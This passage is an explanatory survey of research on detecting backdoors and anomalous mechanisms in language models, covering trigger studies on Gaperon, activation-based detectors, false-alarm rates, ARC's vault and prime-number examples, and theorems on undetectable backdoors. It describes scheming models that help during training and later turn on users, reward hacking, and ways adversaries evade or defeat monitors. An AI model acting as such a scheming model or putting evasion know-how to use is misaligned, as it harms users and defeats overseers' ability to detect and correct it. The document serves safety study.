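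Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether backdoors do the same. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin-sounding words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. Most research on backdoors uses triggers added by fine-tuning, although an attacker could plant them in web pages that end up in pretraining data.

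The researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads that respond to a trigger. For each language, they wrote ten fake triggers, each with as many tokens as the real one. They ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally control the output language, they compared English passages with passages in the target language, without any triggers.

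They then took the ten heads with the largest effects in each test and calculated the Jaccard index:

J = number of heads on both lists ÷ number of heads on either list.

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists from the 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter model would share 0.1 heads on average. This baseline is rather easy to beat, because both tests measure the probability of the same continuation and so favour heads that influence the output directly. A comparison with heads that matter for an unrelated task would be more informative. But the results for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, show that the shared language heads aren't a by-product of the backdoors.

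Lasnier and colleagues conclude that if such triggers work through the model's normal machinery, looking for out-of-distribution activations "has a blind spot". They did not run an anomaly detector, though, and the same head can produce different activations on triggered and ordinary text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they compared the average output of the most important shared head after the French trigger with its average in ordinary French text. The cosine similarity was 0.37 (an angle of 68 degrees). Across all models and languages, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. A detector might therefore be able to detect unusual output from these heads, and Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring them.

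It is also unclear how much the French trigger depends on the shared heads. Disabling them made German continuations less likely but had almost no effect on French ones in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think these models learned several ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it.

### A detour through the middle layers

Several of the same researchers then traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026). They found that in layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at its last token. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that token through the middle layers, until the MLP in the last layer converts it into a preference for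 French words. This MLP accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

In the middle stage, from layer 17 to layer 26, classifiers that could recognise ordinary French at every layer labelled the triggered activations as English. Corrupting the last token's activations at any single layer still prevented the switch to French, which shows that the signal was present. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it travels in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that normally separates French from English, where a defence that looks for signs of French would miss it.

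The evidence that the subspace is orthogonal is weaker than the evidence for the three stages. The classifiers were trained on 30 pairs of sentences. Many different directions can separate 60 points in 4,096 dimensions, and each classifier uses only one of them. Kulumba and colleagues also found that, in layers 16 to 29, the difference between French and English varied so much between sentence pairs that there was no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

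A separate subspace could help an anomaly detector. If ordinary text varies little along the signal's direction, the Mahalanobis distance gives that direction a large weight. But a direction can be unrelated to the choice between French and English and still vary a lot with topic or style. The study did not measure how much ordinary text varies along the signal's direction, which determines whether a detector would flag the signal.

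### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies cover the French trigger in the same 8-billion-parameter model, so any disagreement about that trigger must come from their methods. Lasnier and colleagues patched attention heads with average outputs and used fake triggers for comparison. Kulumba and colleagues patched whole layers and MLPs as well as heads, used each prompt's own activations, and replaced the trigger with noise.

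The results are compatible if the trigger's signal travels separately through the middle layers and joins the normal language machinery near the output. The heads that stood out in the first study were mostly in the upper layers, such as 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues also think their last stage confirms the earlier finding.

The details fit less well. Kulumba and colleagues found no clear positive contribution from any component between layers 8 and 30, apart from attention in layer 17, whose effect varied greatly between prompts. If the heads in layers 27 and 30 were essential, they should have made a clear contribution too. The last stage also depends mainly on an MLP, and the first study did not test MLPs. The shared heads may therefore matter less for French than their place in the first study's top ten suggests, which would also explain why disabling them had so little effect.

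A third study of these models helps locate the possible blind spot. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations and searched for features that were active on the last token of a trigger but not on translation requests or general text. The table shows the best F1 score for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, by layer and SAE training text. The layer 31 result covers only the residual stream, while the others also include attention and MLP outputs.

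| Layer | Ordinary pretraining text | Text with extra triggers | Text without triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 26 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 31 | – | 0.32 | – |

The trigger left a clear trace in the middle layers, even in SAEs trained without it. The trace had largely faded by the last layer, where the best feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from triggers. That feature mostly promoted common French words. By this point, the model is about to write French, and its activations contain little information about why. The blind spot that Lasnier and colleagues describe is therefore plausible near the output, but less so in the middle layers.

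These results do not show that an anomaly detector would succeed at layer 15. Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and used them to choose the best of tens of thousands of features. Their comparison texts also contained no fake triggers, so a feature could score well just by recognising an odd Latin word. Some of the best features had little effect on the behaviour. Attention and MLP features at layer 15 identified the French trigger perfectly, but disabling them reduced the rate of French output by at most two percentage points. Disabling residual-stream features in one SAE reduced it from 82% to 3%.

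### The wrong layer or token

The best layer for Gaperon may not be the best for another model. Min and colleagues monitor every layer because they found the signal from backdoors in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen, and the late layers of Gemma-2.

Monitoring every layer again dilutes the signal somewhat. Suppose a model has 32 layers whose anomaly scores vary independently, and a mechanism raises one of these scores by three standard deviations. A squared distance combining all 32 scores would have an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.98 for a detector that read only the affected layer. The loss is much smaller than with 4,096 separate directions, so monitoring every layer is still reasonable when the affected layer is unknown.

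Detection also depends on which token the detector reads. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger's tokens one at a time from layer 28 onwards, only corrupting the last one had much effect. A detector that read any of the other eight at that depth would probably miss the signal. In these experiments the trigger came at the end of the prompt, where many detectors read. If more text follows the trigger, attention heads have to carry the signal forward, and a detector at the end of the prompt can use only what has arrived by the layer it reads.

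### Where normal data already covers the region

Sometimes the activations change a lot but end up in a region that normal inputs already occupy. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat that made it answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. At layer 1, harmful requests had similar activations with and without the trigger. At layers 11 and 21, the activations for triggered requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, and at layer 31 they were more similar to those for harmless requests than to those for untriggered harmful ones.

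This could reverse a detector's ranking. If the trusted set contains only harmless requests, a harmful request that the model refuses may look more anomalous than one it answers because of the backdoor. However, the evidence consists of plots and average similarities, and triggered requests could be closer to the harmless group but still outside it. The backdoors also worked on only about two thirds of the test requests when the trigger came first, so the averages may mix successful and failed attacks.

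The trusted set may also include the trigger. In the ordinary pretraining text that Antoun and colleagues used, about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger, so a trusted set of 250,000 such examples would include about 50 with triggers. If the activations for those 50 examples were close together, a detector that measures the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour could rate a new triggered input as normal.

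An attacker may not need to plant a trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, nothing fundamental distinguishes a planted trigger from a feature that was already there. Its example is a tennis ball, which can act as a natural trigger for networks trained on ImageNet. If the network responds to the tennis ball just as it did in training, its mechanism is not anomalous by Christiano's test, even though someone is exploiting it, so a detector of unusual mechanisms should not flag it.

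### When to expect a geometric trace

If nobody has trained the model to hide the mechanism, a detector should be able to find a geometric trace under the conditions below. A developer can check some of these conditions before encountering any anomaly.

| Condition | Can a developer check it in advance? |
|---|---|
| The fitted description matches normal activations | Yes, with trusted inputs not used for fitting |
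| The trusted set doesn't cover the anomalous region | Partly, by searching it for known triggers and small, unusual clusters |
| The mechanism changes activations at the layer and token that the detector reads | Only for known mechanisms, for example by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model |
| The shift is large compared with normal variation in the score | Partly: trusted data show how large a shift must be, but not how large it will be |
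| The score gives enough weight to the direction of the shift | Partly: the weights are known, but the direction is not |

A developer can test for the last two conditions without any real anomalies. They can take activations from held-out trusted inputs, add artificial shifts of different sizes in different directions, and record which ones the detector catches. Unlike the calculation for 4,096 dimensions, this test doesn't assume that activations are Gaussian. The test might show, for example, that a detector catches shifts of 15 standard deviations in most directions but misses shifts of 5.

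Such a test can rule out a detector that is too insensitive, but it can't show that a real mechanism will produce a large enough shift to detect. EleutherAI used a separation measure to address that question for quirky models, but the measure requires labelled anomalies. Planted backdoors can give a rough idea if they include some that are hard to detect. Keenan and colleagues found that activation-based detectors had AUROCs above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but did worse on one that depended on context.

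## Can an alarm tell a harmful mechanism from an unfamiliar input?

The rarer harmful inputs are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose one input in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful inputs while flagging 1% of the rest. In a million inputs, it catches 9 of the 10 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

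More generally, if a share π of inputs is harmful, and the detector catches a share t of those and flags a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

For half of the alarms to be real, f must be about πt, which is less than one in 100,000 here. A developer can lower f by raising the threshold, but that also lowers t. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow Gaussian distributions of equal width. The detector in this example then has an AUROC of about 0.995, but it catches only about 14% of harmful inputs when the threshold is high enough for half of its alarms to be real.

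Checking that a threshold is strict enough is also hard. The false-alarm rate in this case would have to be about 1.4 in a million. A developer who sees no false alarms in n held-out trusted inputs can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Checking for a rate this low would therefore take about two million trusted inputs, and Min and colleagues had 200.

### What happens after an alarm

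False alarms do the least harm when an alarm only leads to a closer look. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute checks every interaction and passes the uncertain ones to a language model that needs more. A false alarm in the first stage then only uses extra compute. In the example above, the language model would check about 1% of the traffic. If it also catches 90% of the harmful inputs it checks and flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 8 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, few enough for people to review.

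This calculation assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, combining a probe with a weaker monitor worked better than either alone, which suggests their mistakes differ at least partly. Both could still misclassify a strange but harmless input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a cascade for detecting misuse that achieved most of the language model's performance with little more compute than the probe uses.

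Those probes detect a specified kind of input. An anomaly detector can signal to the second monitor that an input is unusual, but not what might be wrong with it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) gives some idea of what an anomaly detector loses by having no criterion of harm. It tested probes that detect malicious inputs by reading a model's activations after a suffix that asks the model to classify the input. A suffix with a meaningless criterion was enough to improve the ranking of inputs, but naming the real criterion also improved precision at low false-alarm rates.

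A cascade also can't catch cases that its first stage misses. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning shows people only the interactions that appear problematic. According to the trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended real-world traffic.

Another use is to clean training data, and Johnston and colleagues suggest flagging anomalous training signals so that developers can investigate or discard them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a developer who discarded every flagged example would lose 10,000 out of a million good ones. That loss would be acceptable if they were a random sample, but an anomaly detector removes the most unusual examples, which may be the ones that teach a model to handle rare situations. Johnston and colleagues conclude that current methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably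 not for high-stakes ones.

Blocking is the most disruptive response to an alarm. If a detector checks every step of an AI agent's work and each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a task of 100 harmless steps has a 63% chance of being interrupted. In Christiano's original proposal for ARC, people respond to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. Christiano notes that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

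### New inputs from the same source

The false-alarm rate can be lower than 1%. In the 2023 interview with Filan, Xu argued that a developer can make it very low by collecting more data, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. With a million trusted inputs, a detector that flags every mechanism it hasn't seen before should raise false alarms on the order of once in a million inputs, because any mechanism much more common than that would probably have appeared in the trusted data.

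This is right for any single mechanism, but normal behaviour may involve many rare ones. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input involves a new mechanism is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. If 1,000 mechanisms each appeared once among the million trusted inputs, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than Xu's figure.

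A detector with a single anomaly score can reach Xu's figure. If its threshold is the highest score among n trusted inputs, a new normal input exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to have the highest score. But the highest score among a million inputs may be too high a threshold to catch many anomalies.

Neither calculation holds once the world changes. Xu gave the example of a model that has seen only dates before 2023 but is still used in 2024. A detector that flags any change in what was constant across the trusted set would flag every input that mentions the new date. Filan added that users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had argued with it about what year it was.

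### When the diamond is safe for a new reason

ARC recognised this problem in 2022. In the vault example, a diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a thief, or because somebody tampered with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a clever defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the detector may flag both.

Christiano's proposed algorithm breaks the explanation of the trusted cases into separate reasons, and lets the detector leave out any set of reasons that together account for no more than a small share ε of those cases. The detector raises an alarm if any permitted omission leaves a new case unexplained. The developer sets ε a little higher than the share of trusted cases that might involve undetected tampering.

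Suppose the diamond appeared safe because nobody tried to steal it (90% of trusted cases), a lock held (8%), a guard caught the thief (1.5%), or a net fell on the thief (0.5%). With ε = 1%, the detector can't leave out the guard, but it can leave out the net, so it raises an alarm every time a net saves the diamond. The alarm indicates only that the reason was rare, which doesn't show whether it was good or bad. Activation detectors that score inputs by distance or density have the same limitation.

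ARC's blog refers readers to a sequence of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on the obstacles to ARC's plans. Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. No trusted case involved nanobots, and Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this rescue and still exclude tampering with the cameras.

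Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, for example whenever a thief brings a slightly different drill. Others at ARC expect them only in more outlandish situations. As Matolcsi acknowledges, this disagreement is hard to settle because there is no algorithm to count false alarms on.

In the interview with Filan, Xu replied by narrowing what the detector checks. It would check whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason and ignore why the diamond is still in the vault. Suppose the devil turns up and the AI can keep the diamond only by winning a game of chess. The chess is new, but the detector would raise no alarm because the camera still shows a diamond by the usual process, in which light reflects from a real one.

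To use this idea, a developer has to find the part of the network that represents that step. Filan pointed out that this may be about as hard as working out the network's mechanisms, and Xu had no method for doing it. Choosing a layer for an activation detector is a crude substitute, since one layer may carry information about the chess, the diamond and the camera at once.

### When betrayal is the usual reason

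Matolcsi's other main objection concerns a scheming model, one that behaves well only because this serves some hidden goal. Such a model might always take whatever action will give it the most power in the long run, which means being helpful during training and one day turning on its users. At this level of description, it betrays them for the same reason that it used to help them. It may also have done small, unnoticed damage during training, in which case the trusted set already contains examples of sabotage.

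Filan raised a similar worry in 2023. Learning a new board game requires thinking about new things, so it counts as familiar reasoning only under a very general description. But a description that general might also cover a model that is always waiting until it can take over.

ARC hoped that the two behaviours would differ in what makes the model's answers vary. During training, a scheming model has decided to answer honestly, and its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary. After the betrayal, its answers vary because its strategy varies. A monitor could detect this change because the decision to be honest was the same in every trusted case.

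But the date was also the same in every trusted case, so a detector sensitive enough to flag any change in what those cases shared will also flag the new year. A detector that ignores harmless changes may also miss the betrayal. This makes Matolcsi's two objections harder to answer together than separately. Christiano points out that false alarms matter less when the aim is to catch a scheming model, because people could supervise every unfamiliar situation. That works only if unfamiliar situations are rare enough to supervise and people can recognise a betrayal.

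### Tampering that stops halfway

ARC proposes using more than one sensor to tell a clever defence from tampering. Xu's example has a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases and both sensors are accurate. Each sensor is then on 50% of the time. If they were independent, they would be on together 25% of the time, but they are on together 50% of the time because the diamond affects both.

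Any explanation of the trusted cases has to include this common cause, but it can leave out the possibility that two separate faults coincide, because that almost never occurred. When both sensors are on in a new case, the detector searches for an explanation that accounts for each sensor separately but for as little of their agreement as possible. If the AI defended the diamond in a new way, the diamond's presence is the only explanation for either sensor, and it also explains why they agree. If somebody tampered with both sensors, the detector can explain each one by its own tampering without explaining their agreement, so it raises an alarm.

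Matolcsi describes a version that deletes half the steps in the AI's plan and predicts what the cameras would show. If the plan was an honest defence, the door might stay unlocked and the diamond might disappear, but all the cameras would then show an empty vault. If the plan was to tamper with two cameras, deleting half of it might leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty vault.

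Matolcsi doesn't think the number of ways to delete steps is a serious problem, even though a plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets. A simple calculation supports this view. If tampering with each of two cameras takes ten steps, all of them necessary, deleting a random half of the plan's steps will leave exactly one camera altered about once in 500 tries.

Other weaknesses are more serious:

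- The AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Deleting part of that plan would probably either prevent the tampering altogether or leave all of it in place, and the cameras would agree in both cases.
- A thief might tamper with the cameras while the AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's steps would leave some cameras undefended, so the cameras would disagree and the detector would flag an honest AI. ARC acknowledges this problem and has no solution.
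- ARC would prefer to delete parts of the explanation instead of physical steps, which might help when the AI hires people. But an honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi can't tell whether deleting such a fact would make the predicted images disagree.

Matolcsi also found no concrete proposal for carrying out these deletions with ARC's methods, but does support cruder experiments in which researchers add noise to a model's activations and look for signs of deception.

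### A composite number that passes as prime

All of these proposals assume that an efficient method can tell the two mechanisms apart. In a December 2022 post for ARC, Christiano asked whether this is always possible, and used tests for prime numbers as the hardest example available.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a smaller number a and computes the remainder of aⁿ when divided by n, and n passes if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice.

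The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat proved that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the three factors of 561, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, by 11 or by 17, and therefore also when divided by 561. Multiplying by a gives a⁵⁶¹ a remainder of a. (If a is divisible by one of the factors, both sides leave a remainder of 0 for that factor, so 561 still passes.)

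A number can therefore pass either because it is prime or because its factors happen to be related in this way. In Christiano's analogy, passing the test stands for sensors that show happy people, being prime stands for people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers stand for tampering. The danger comes from searching for a number that passes and also has some other useful property. For example, a search for the smallest number above 3 that passes for every a and is divisible by 3 finds 561. This is a Carmichael number, since no prime above 3 is divisible by 3.

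In this case a better test exists. If p is prime, only 1 and p − 1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1. This is because p has to divide x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors. The Rabin–Miller test looks for a violation of this rule. With a = 2, these are the remainders on division by 561:

| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
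| Remainder | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Each number is the square of the one before, less a multiple of 561. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime.

A common way to compute 2⁵⁶¹ modulo 561 by repeated squaring produces 67 immediately before 1, so the Fermat test's own intermediate values already show that 561 is composite. Neither value is unusual on its own, so a detector that scored each step separately would miss this evidence. The screen in the vault likewise produced a new combination of familiar values.

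### Are different mechanisms always distinguishable?

Christiano knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms could produce the same output and there was no efficient way to tell which one had. He considered this weak evidence that different mechanisms are always distinguishable. The claim would have to hold for every possible computation, and it is hard to search for counterexamples when nobody has defined "different mechanisms" precisely.

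Training may also fail to find a good test even if one exists. People knew the Fermat test long before the Rabin–Miller test, and a neural network could learn a simple test and never learn the better one. Christiano saw no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into the Rabin–Miller test automatically. A method that did so without using any facts about numbers would produce a result that mathematicians found only in the 1970s.

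Christiano guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. He still considered that high enough to make the question a significant priority.

If the claim is false, no efficiently computable score based on the activations would separate the mechanisms in the cases where the claim fails, and interpretability research would face the same barrier. ARC considered some alternatives, such as making sensors so hard to tamper with that doing the real task is easier. If the claim is true, an efficient test exists, but it need not resemble a distance or a density. A true claim would therefore remove a theoretical obstacle without showing that any detector tested so far can separate the mechanisms.

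### Where ARC stands in 2026

By 2026, mechanistic anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner" at ARC. An overview that year by ARC's Mike Winer lists it as the only optional ingredient of the programme. Winer thinks it would cure both deceptive alignment (a model behaving well only to avoid correction) and reward hacking (a model earning its reward in unintended ways). But the idea still has no precise conjecture or serious evidence behind it, and Winer doesn't think anyone at ARC can explain how it would work. Many of Winer's colleagues still believe such a method is possible.

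Part of the difficulty is defining an explanation. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ARC's idea of one with the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any of them, we would expect each to average 4.5, so our best guess for their sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If we work out that the first digit is 5, the guess becomes 90.5. Once we have worked out all twenty, it equals the true sum, 78. An explanation of a neural network would similarly be a set of facts that brings an estimate of its behaviour close to the truth.

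They wanted a general rule for combining such facts and tried requiring that the estimator's errors be unpredictable. For one test problem, they proved that the most direct way to meet this requirement exactly is computationally infeasible under standard assumptions. Approximate versions were feasible in some cases.

ARC now focuses on using a network's weights to estimate what it will do, without relying on sample outputs. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically and to train the model until that estimate is very low. This would require a definition of catastrophe rather than of an anomalous mechanism.

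In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced a return as executive director and gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding these explanations is practical. In a footnote, Christiano repeats the original idea that explanations could help developers define training goals in terms of the causes of what they observe. Developers could then reward a model for keeping the diamond in the vault rather than for producing a picture of one. ARC has spent little time on this recently because Christiano expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

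## What limits detection when an adversary knows the detector?

Most experiments so far have not included an adversary trying to evade the detector. Adversaries who prepared for activation-based detectors have defeated them. Whether they can always do so depends on what the adversary controls and what the defender can see.

### What the adversary controls

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by whether they control the inputs, the training data, the labels, the model's weights or the source code, and separately by how much they know about the system. Each kind of control casts doubt on a different assumption behind geometric detection.

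An attacker who controls only the inputs can't change the network, but can search for a harmful input with ordinary activations. This casts doubt on the assumption that harmful inputs produce activations far from those of normal inputs. NIST cites a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a detector doesn't avoid the problem of making a classifier robust.

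An attacker who controls some of the training data can contaminate the trusted set if that set comes from the same source as the training data. They can also undermine the assumption that poisoned examples form a separate group. According to NIST, both spectral signatures and activation clustering failed on malware classifiers when the poisoned examples had correct labels. But this attacker can influence the weights only through ordinary training.

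An adversary who sets the weights directly or changes the training code can influence how the network represents every input. The defender can then no longer assume that a different mechanism will change the activations enough for an anomaly score to detect it.

A model that behaves well only during training doesn't fit any of these cases, since nobody planted the bad behaviour. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the training process as the attacker. This is a worst-case assumption, but it lets ARC apply theorems about backdoors to deceptive models.

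### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets its other customers change a few details of an application so that the classifier approves it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about whether the bank could detect this backdoor.

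The first theorem applies to any training procedure. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography requires the same assumption. If it holds, the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the classifier. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Even with the weights, the bank can't efficiently find a single input on which the classifier differs from an honestly trained one.

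The second theorem is more relevant to geometric detection because the bank sees the model's architecture, weights and training data, yet still can't efficiently tell whether it has a backdoor. This covers any efficient test of the whole model based on its activations. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral methods must also fail unless they solve the underlying mathematical problem. For one type of network, that problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and is a foundation of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it is the planted clique problem of finding a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a random graph.

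The second theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights, in which training adjusts only the output layer. Modern networks train all their layers, and it is an open question whether such a backdoor could survive full training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice-based version, people without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

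One theorem shows that even a defender with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell a backdoored deep network from an honest one under three conditions: the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, the first layer compresses n input numbers to m using fixed random weights, and the remaining layers together neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Under these conditions, the honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution. The defender's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, that is about 1%.

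The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. The backdoor would also limit a detector that scores inputs one at a time. The later layers can't bring distant points very close together, so the two inputs must already have nearly the same activations after the first layer. A detector that measures distance there would give both inputs almost the same score, so it could flag the altered input only if it also flagged the original.

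### Backdoors planted through labels

An attacker who can only poison data can't achieve this kind of secrecy in the same way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors where the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the examples' labels. The attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and if training can teach a model the rule from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training.

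Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single position, the backdoored models classified new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders given the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, although the models had memorised most of their training examples.

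But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and has none before the first triggered input arrives. An existing tool for guessing triggers partly filled this gap. Its guesses were as useful as true labels when the trigger was one string or two that had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule accurately, even with 10,000 examples.

### Judging one input at a time

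The bank doesn't have to decide whether its classifier has a backdoor. It could check each application as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1 to every input. The function must come from a class that both players know.
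2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender can examine the function's full description and draw random examples, and then has to decide which case it is.

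The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and swap their roles, leaving no way to tell which is the original.

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. Functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because they can label one point either way but can't label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points 1, 0, 1 in increasing order. For neural networks, according to ARC, the VC dimension is similar to the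 number of parameters.

If the defender has unlimited computing power and the class has VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) × d × ε,

or one half if that is larger, with the constant known only to lie within fixed limits. Defence is reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

Suppose a class of functions can label d points in every possible way, and the inputs are spread evenly over those points. An attacker who changes only the trigger's label affects 1/d of the inputs. Every labelling is equally plausible, so the defender can only guess whether the label was changed.

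When ε is small enough, the defender wins by training many new models, each on a modest number of examples labelled by the suspect function. With about 1/(5ε) examples, the chance that any of them is an input on which f and f* disagree is at most roughly one in five, so most of the new models learn only the original behaviour. The defender then runs the new models on the input and raises an alarm if their majority output differs from the suspect function's. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to defend against in this game, because it is less likely to appear in the new models' training data.

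With the constants in the proof, the chance of failure is no more than about 15dε. If d is eight billion, the guarantee reaches 99% only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 12 trillion. This defence also takes exponential time and does not use activations.

### Defenders with limited time

The result changes if the defender must be efficient. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which can express roughly what neural networks can, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. This holds even if the backdoor changes the output for only one input.

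The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The defender in the game has the full description of the circuit, so the result rules out every efficient score based on the circuit's internal values, including any distance or density.

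For simpler functions, internal values can be enough for detection. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an endpoint that gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that when inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count the questions the tree asks and raise an alarm if there are unusually many.

Suppose the original and backdoored trees each have at most 1,000 endpoints, and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Any input that follows the same paths as the trigger through both trees also gets a different answer from each tree. Each question on these paths can at most halve the share of inputs that follow them, so the two paths must contain at least 60 questions in total. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following a path with 30 or more questions in the original tree, so the trigger's path through the backdoored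 tree will almost always contain more than 30.

This is similar to a density score, since few inputs take any given long path. It is difficult to extend to other functions. For a formula made of "and" and "or" steps, a defender might check whether any step receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every step receives each possible combination on at least an eighth of random inputs, even though the formula gives the wrong answer on exactly one input. Checking each step separately misses the backdoor, as with the Fermat test on 561. An equivalent version of Read's formula does contain a value that almost never occurs, so rewriting formulas before checking them might help.

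### From worst cases to trained networks

The impossibility theorem shows that some functions are indefensible, but it doesn't show that training produces them. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the scrambled program in the proof. ARC still takes the problem seriously, because most trained networks are hard for researchers to understand, and less perfect scrambling might defeat practical detectors.

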